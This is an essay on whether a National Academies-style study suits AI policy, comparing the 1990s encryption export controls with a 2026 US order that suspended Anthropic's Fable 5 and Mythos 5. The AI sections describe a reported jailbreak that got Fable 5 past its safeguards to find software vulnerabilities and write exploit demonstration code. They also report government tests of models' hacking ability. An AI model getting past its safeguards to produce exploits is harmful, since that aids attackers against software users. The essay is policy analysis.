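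Congress continued to hear the committee's argument after the report came out. On 9 July 1997 Dam repeated to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government should not push key recovery, which he called "promising but unproven". At a hearing of the same committee that day, Freeh criticised a bill for allowing strong encryption without key recovery. In 1998 the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for members of Congress, still gave the National Research Council report its own heading. Legislators evidently took the report seriously, but testimony and briefings do not show that it changed any votes.

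### Other pressures on the administration

Officials themselves acknowledged pressure from Congress. By 1999 the Security and Freedom Through Encryption bill, which would have loosened export controls, had 257 co-sponsors among the House's 435 members. Five committees had approved versions of it by 23 July, and the administration announced its new policy less than eight weeks later. The bill might still have failed, because the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees had rewritten it to strengthen the president's power to restrict exports. The administration kept control of the terms by acting first, and Congress never passed an encryption law.

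Industry had also become better organised. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and groups, from Microsoft to the National Rifle Association, formed Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby against export controls and mandatory key recovery. The same month, the administration began what it called an intensive dialogue with industry. That year the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002.

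Foreign competition is harder to assess because the government changed its account of it. In early 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration, in *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, put the number of foreign encryption products at 656 but denied that they seriously threatened American dominance. George Washington University later counted more than 800, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. In early 2000 the bureau said that its new policy "responds to international marketplace developments". The market probably did not change that much in a year, so officials may have chosen the new wording partly to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

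Network Associates had already found a way around the export controls. It owned PGP, a program with 128-bit encryption that it could not export, but a book containing the program's specifications could legally leave the country. In 1998 a Swiss company used such a book to write its own version, which a Dutch firm sold under the PGP name.

The difference between a book and a disk also mattered in court. Daniel Bernstein, a professor at the University of Illinois, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In April 1996, before the committee reported, a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech under the Constitution. An appeals court upheld Bernstein's challenge to the export rules in May 1999. The January 2000 regulations allowed the export of source code that was published without royalties, a provision missing from an earlier draft. The lawsuit may explain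 why it was added, although industry and privacy groups had also complained about the omission. The lawsuit explains less about how the regulations treated commercial products, and other judges had ruled for the government.

The DES breaks may have contributed to the 1998 change. Gore dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products two months after EFF's machine broke DES, when there was less reason to fight over that key length. Key recovery was also failing abroad. Deutch's plan had depended on other countries adopting key recovery, but in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse or reject it, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations.

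The report probably helped bring about the 56-bit offer of 1996, when it was new and officials felt obliged to claim its support. Congress and industry seem to have been much stronger causes of the changes of 1998 to 2000 than the report. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a study from the same institution, attributes the relaxation to the needs of electronic commerce and concern about American competitiveness, and does not credit the 1996 committee.

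### Why the 2018 committee did not choose

The 2018 study responded to a new version of the old dispute. Phones and messaging services had begun to encrypt data by default, often with keys that only the user held, and in 2014 the FBI director, James Comey, complained that the police often had the legal authority to obtain evidence but lacked the technical ability. The committee set out four broad options for the government:

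- pass no law regulating encryption
- give the police and intelligence agencies more resources to obtain unencrypted data
- require companies to provide access by whatever means they choose
- require a particular technical method

The National Academies committee offered eight questions to ask of any proposal for government access, but recommended no proposal. The questions cover whether a proposal would give investigators the access they want, how it would affect security, privacy and commerce, what it would cost and who would pay, whether it fits existing law, how it would work internationally, and whether anybody could oversee it effectively. The committee tried the questions on three technical schemes, but did not say whether the government should adopt any of them.

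One explanation is the lack of data. Nobody had complete figures on how often encryption hindered investigations, or knew how many criminals would switch to products without government access or how many foreign customers would abandon American products. But the 1996 committee faced similar gaps and treated ignorance about escrow as a reason for the government to hold back. The 2018 committee could have argued the same way, and it had some evidence about the consequences of restraint. Its report cites Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, who said in 2015 that the agency was better at collecting signals intelligence than ever before, even though the government had abandoned key recovery.

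Compromise was also harder in 2018. The 1996 committee could recommend a key length between the two sides' positions and stronger products for selected customers. By 2018 the main dispute was whether companies should have to build in government access at all. The 2018 committee concluded that any such access weakens security to some degree and that its absence hampers investigations to some degree, so a recommendation would have meant deciding which harm to accept. Compromises such as limiting access to locked phones or serious crimes were available, but each still required some form of access.

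The committee's instructions probably mattered most. Congress had asked the 1996 committee for recommendations, and two departments involved in the dispute had paid for them. The 2018 committee was not asked to review specific proposals, and it was funded by the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations and the National Science Foundation. It did make some judgements, such as dismissing extra penalties for criminals who use encryption, an idea close to Recommendation 5.4, for much the same reason that the Georgia activists had given in 1996. But it did not even endorse more training and money for the police, which the 1996 committee had recommended and which did not require weakening anybody's encryption.

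## Whether such a study is a good way to assess AI

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a new kind of software. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the AI company Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

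The two products shared one underlying model, which Anthropic had released three days before the order. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a small group of trusted partners received it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against such uses. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

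Officials gave several reasons for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly".

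Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but nobody in government has published a rebuttal. The company regained permission after it trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised government evaluators more early access to its most advanced models.

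Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Lawyers doubted that it covered the use of Fable 5, because customers use the model over the internet while its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on Anthropic's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government could plausibly control the weights but found it far from clear that remote use was an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

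Several critics compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, said that such limits on software had generally failed, though he also blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a munition. EFF, which had fought the encryption controls in court, argued again that code is speech. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, wrote that the Clinton administration moved encryption to the Commerce Department once it saw that nobody could contain published mathematics. Deutch's memos complicate that account, since they show that officials offered the transfer to win industry's support for key recovery.

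The closest parallels are in two details. The 1996 committee objected to a rule that stopped American firms from hiring foreigners to write encryption code, and the June letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's best models. The government also kept its evidence secret, as it had during the encryption dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not even published the order.

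### The case for a study, and the rival proposals

Few people have argued in public about an Academies study of AI as such. In *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney 2026), Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, makes the general case that the Academies have "played a leading role" in advising decision-makers whenever a breakthrough technology emerged, though he is speaking for his own institution. Dam and Lin's account of the 1996 study offers firmer reasons. Its members came from opposing sides, defence agencies were legally required to cooperate, members with security clearances could question officials on the public's behalf, and anyone could challenge the published argument. In June 2026, by contrast, the public had only a secret letter, a company's denial and Sacks's posts on X.

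A committee could usefully work out how serious a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed standard exists, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
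- how easily other people can find it

These criteria are sensible, but the companies would be writing a standard for judging their own products. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is also a major investor in Anthropic. The Academies' rules against personal financial stakes would make a committee more independent of the result.

Those who want something faster or more powerful mostly propose other bodies. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to set up a commission that would make an initial report within six months. Its members would include former officials, AI developers, public-interest representatives and independent experts, as in 1996, but also the leaders of the relevant congressional committees. Those legislators could turn the advice into law, which an Academies committee cannot do. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint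 Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a committee of Congress itself, on the grounds that the danger from automated AI research is too urgent to wait. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to act, because only a statute could set binding standards for switching models on and off.

The Academies' own record supports two more objections. First, sponsors shape a study's conclusions by choosing its questions. Nobody asked the 2018 encryption committee to review specific proposals, and it recommended none. Second, a consensus may conceal disagreement. If the Academies again looked for members able to agree, as they did in 1993, they might pass over both researchers who want companies to stop building stronger models and those who think the danger is mostly hype. The remaining members might well agree, but Congress would learn little about the dispute it had to settle.

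No bill or published proposal appears to call for a broad Academies study of advanced AI on the 1996 model. The nearest is H.R. 6402, introduced by Representative Kevin Kiley in December 2025, which would ask the National Academy of Sciences for guiding principles on AI research and a plan for safety grants, according to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*. The much larger Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, assigns its studies to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Commerce and Labor Departments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Congress has also given some of the work to the Pentagon, where the defence act for 2026 requires a steering committee of senior officials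 to make policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

### Thirty months against one week

The 1996 report came out 30 months after Congress called for it. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and on 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot was due to release the weights, which would let anybody run the model, by 27 July.

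*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. On a test of 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The institutes had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures compare what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

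A government cannot learn from a test of this kind whether to require export licences, make companies liable or leave them alone. Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. Within days, the two sides still disagreed over what one bypass of those safeguards justified. Rapid testing would not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about how much risk to accept as well as about the facts.

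However, the evidence in a slow study can go out of date before the report appears. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. The 1996 committee also took 18 months from its first meeting to its report. An AI committee that took its evidence at the start of such a period would have been describing a much weaker technology by the end. The 1996 forecast about DES failed quickly even though the cost of computing was falling at a fairly steady rate, and AI's progress is harder to predict.

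Some of the delay in the 1990s was avoidable, since the Defense Department took ten months to sign the contract. Baird's proposed six-month timetable has a precedent. The Markle Foundation, which she once led, convened a task force after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within six months the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to carry out its recommendations. But by her account the ideas became law only after the official 9/11 Commission had absorbed them over the next 20 months. Even if a report is quick, its recommendations may not become law until a slower body with more authority takes them up.

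### Evidence in companies' hands

In the 1990s the government held most of the secret evidence, and Congress could order defence agencies to share it. Companies now hold much of the key evidence about AI, including unreleased models, internal tests and records of misuse. A clause like the one that made the NSA cooperate would not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to show a committee anything. In June the government itself acted on one company's report about another company's product.

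The 1996 committee trusted the agencies partly because they had every reason to make their best case. An AI company, by contrast, wants investors to believe its models are powerful and regulators to believe they are safe, and it may present the same test differently to each. A committee studying AI would therefore need either access to the models or testers it trusted, as well as briefings.

Congress could provide that access. The draft Great American AI Act would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire licensed auditors, who would have access to company materials and report to CAISI. State attorneys general could also request the audit reports. Adding a study committee to the recipients would be a small change, though companies would want their trade secrets protected. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and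 Trahan have since introduced a separate bill requiring independent audits.

Finding members would also be harder. The Academies exclude people with a substantial personal stake in the outcome, and many of the engineers who know the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them. A recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so even a small holding could be valuable. The 1996 committee could include Ronald Graham, who worked for AT&T, because AT&T's business did not depend on encrypted telephones. A committee without current AI company staff would have to rely more on academics, former employees and government testers.

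The 1996 finding that outsiders could debate the broad outlines of policy without access to secrets probably applies in part to AI. Anyone can debate whether remote use should need a licence, but estimating how soon competitors will match Mythos 5 requires knowledge of unreleased models. That estimate largely determines how much a control is worth.

### How AI spreads

Cody argues that a trained model, like an encryption program, is a file that can be sent abroad in seconds. He accepts that controls on chip-making equipment have slowed China, because chips are physical goods that only a few producers make. His comparison fits a model whose weights have been published or stolen, but it fits Fable 5 poorly, because Anthropic had kept the weights and could cut off its users within hours. Nobody could have cut off people who had PGP on their own computers. A government can therefore control access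 to a closed model far more firmly than it ever controlled encryption.

Building an equivalent is also much harder with AI than it was with encryption. A competent programmer in 1996 could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. Open-weight models lower this barrier because anyone who downloads one avoids the cost of training it, but the user still needs powerful hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models is real but narrowing.

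The 1996 committee's argument that controls only provide a delay may thus apply to AI on a different timescale. The official who wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences was asking for such a delay. For Fable 5, the delay was of little use if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could already do what the jailbreak exposed. It also had a drawback. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing, according to EFF, that the order kept the best tools from people who fix flaws. Delay might have been more useful for Mythos 5, whose abilities no other model matched.

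Encryption was also easier for a committee to study because key length gave everyone a common measure. The members could recommend 56 bits and say how much harder that made an attack. AI has no comparable measure. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. An AI committee would have to decide what to measure before it could recommend a threshold.

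### What the Academies have produced on AI

The Academies have published two consensus studies and a rapid expert consultation on AI. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) originated in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required the Defense Department to commission a study of how AI could raise or lower biological risks. The report appeared about 16 months later, in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. The committee found that AI tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not yet design a new self-replicating virus, and it recommended continued monitoring. That September, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not threaten people, but the committee's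 recommendation to keep monitoring held up better than its description of what AI could do.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) took much longer. Congress ordered it in a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. It wanted findings and recommendations on AI's effects across the workforce within two years, according to an online summary, *CIV: National Academies Artificial Intelligence Impact Study on Workforce*. The committee took about four years, and ChatGPT appeared during the study. The committee concluded that AI could raise productivity substantially, that its effects on jobs were uncertain and would depend partly on people's choices, and that the government needed better data to track them. The Great American AI Act would greatly expand the collection of such data, but Trahan's summary does not attribute the idea to the Academies.

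The Academies used their faster format for *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which examined recent advances in AI. Its main conclusion was that AI will raise cybersecurity risks in the near term but can strengthen security in the long run if there is investment and coordination. Both sides in the June dispute could have accepted this conclusion. In the article the Academies published to publicise their AI work, Kearney does not credit any of the three reports with changing a law or a government decision.

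GAO's assessment covers similar topics. Its staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They found that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Their report, published in November 2026, included an incident from that June. GAO works for Congress, so it does not need an outside sponsor for each study. But like the 2018 encryption committee, it left the choice of policy to others. It offered 16 options as "a menu of alternatives", from better sharing of threat information to restricting autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it.

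The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, deals better with the problem of speed. It grew out of a summit of governments in Britain in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. Experts from many countries summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. They deliberately make no policy recommendations, so a government deciding whether to license a model needs advice from another source.

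Two older Academies reports on dual-use science had clearer effects because the government turned their recommendations into lasting policies and, in one case, an advisory board. In 1982 a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied whether open American research was helping the Soviet military. It found that universities contributed little to the leakage of technology and recommended leaving most research open. Three years later President Reagan signed a directive that kept fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the normal means of control. A 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, from a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that needed special review and proposed a standing advisory board. The government created the board that year and adopted a policy with a similar list of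 seven in 2012. The board also dealt with cases that arose after the Fink report. In late 2011 it advised scientists to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. A few months later, after seeing revised papers and new information, it supported publication.
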